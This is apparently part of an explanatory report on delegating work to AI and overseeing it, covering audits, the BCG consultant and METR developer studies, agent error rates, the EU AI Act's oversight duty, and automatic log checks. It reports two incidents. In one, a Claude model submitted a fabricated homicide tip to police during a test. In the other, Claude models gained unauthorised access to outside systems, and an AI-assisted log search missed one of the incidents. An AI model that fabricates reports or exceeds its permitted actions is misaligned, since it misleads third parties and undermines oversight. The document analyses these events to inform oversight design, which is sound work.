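Suppose a firm thinks it is equally likely to resemble A or B, and must use the system for every task or for none. If an error does 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system is worth using only if it is right more than 95% of the time. Firm A would lose the value of 1.08 correct answers per task by using it, and firm B would gain the value of 0.48. Without an audit, the firm should reject the system, because using it would lose an average of 0.30 per task. An audit gives the firm a 50% chance of learning that it resembles B and can gain 0.48. The audit is therefore worth up to 0.24 correct answers per task, or 2,400 over 10,000 tasks.

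If an error did only as much harm as a correct answer does good, both kinds of firm should use the system, and the audit would be a waste of money. The audit would also be unnecessary if the firm knew the error rates by category and could have its staff handle the tables. After deployment, the rule for checks applies to each category separately, so Firm A might check every table but only a sample of the letters.

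### Consultants who relied on the wrong answer

People often delegate without knowing their mix of tasks or the system's error rates. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on this. It appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard D3's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

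In a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

The researchers also designed a task outside GPT-4's ability. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The figures looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it.

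So a general introduction to the tool did not stop people from relying on it too much. The experiment can't show how often such losses occur at work, because the researchers chose this task to make GPT-4 fail. Newer models may well solve it, but the experiment still shows that consultants who could do the task on their own did not recognise that they should.

### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge whether delegating saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7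 Sonnet.

| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) |

At this rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers' estimate implies 48 minutes.

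The participants were free not to use AI when they expected it to be unhelpful, yet in the screen recordings they used it on about five-sixths of the tasks where they could. If they had known which tasks AI would slow down, having the option should not have made them slower. Some may have accepted slower work because it took less effort, but that cannot explain why they believed they had been faster.

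The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but not how AI would affect the time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

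The result applies to early-2025 tools used on large, mature projects that the developers knew very well. In August 2025, METR began a larger study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the original group (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new one (15% shorter to 9% longer).

METR considers these figures very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, so the 2025 slowdown is out of date. The follow-up did not test whether people had become better at judging AI's effect on their speed.

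In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Time saved on writing can also go into checking. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than the gains.

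### Agents and errors that surface late

An agent that carries out a long task has many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but a mistake that nobody notices can affect every later step.

A failure may also reach the outside world before anyone checks the work. On 18 July 2026, during an internal test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited several kinds of action, including submitting anything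 destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic in October. The police found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but they still called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

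Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But a spam filter, not a reviewer, kept the tip from investigators. Checking a sample of an agent's work afterwards can measure how often it does such things, but it can't take back a message already sent. A person or program has to check actions that are hard to undo before the agent takes them.

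### The legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The requirement begins on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products under its first annex, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14* summarises what overseers must be able to do:

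- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system's operation and stop it.

People can press a stop button or reject a recommendation, but the evidence that they know when to do so is much weaker. Most of the bail judges and radiologists would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI. Warning people may not help much either. The freelancers who were told that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong still became more confident in its wrong answers. Oversight is more likely to work where overseers have information that the system lacks, or where they can easily test an answer.

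Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. An overseer who has 30 seconds for each case may rely too much on the system even if its manual explains automation bias well.

Proving that oversight works will be difficult too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess human oversight. Testers could plant known errors in overseers' normal work and count how many they catch. The planted errors would have to be as rare and as subtle as real ones, or the overseers would look better than they are. If 2% of outputs contained a planted error, it would take 1,500 outputs to include 30. Even then, if overseers caught 15 of the 30, their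 true catch rate could be anywhere between about 31% and 69%.

### Relying on automatic checks

The main argument for automatic checks is that they can cover everything. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A simple scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. A person who spent one minute on each flagged record would need about 75 working years. Automatic checks also avoid the lapses in concentration that people have when errors are rare, and for some work, such as a proof in Lean, a program's check is better than any human reader's.

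The same case shows how automatic checks can fail. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records, using an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found those records only later, while preparing material for METR.

The larger search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches each incident only 47% of the time would still find all four about one time in 20. The four incidents also had a common cause, so the search may be worse at finding incidents with other causes.

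A program also checks only what someone thought to specify. The tests supplied to programmers in the coding-agent experiment passed code with silent defects. An AI reviewer is more flexible, but different companies' models often get the same questions wrong, so it may approve errors it would have made itself. Assessors could help decide what to send to people, but simple ones have done poorly within a single benchmark.

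People and automatic checks can divide the work. Suppose a program examines the 10,000 insurance claims, catches 90% of the 200 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims. Reviewers then have 670 claims to read, 180 of which contain errors. The other 9,330 claims contain the 20 errors that the program missed. Reviewers should sample these too, to learn what the program overlooks, but a random sample of 300 would include none of the 20 errors about half the time. If even one of those errors would be disastrous, people have to review every claim or not delegate the work.
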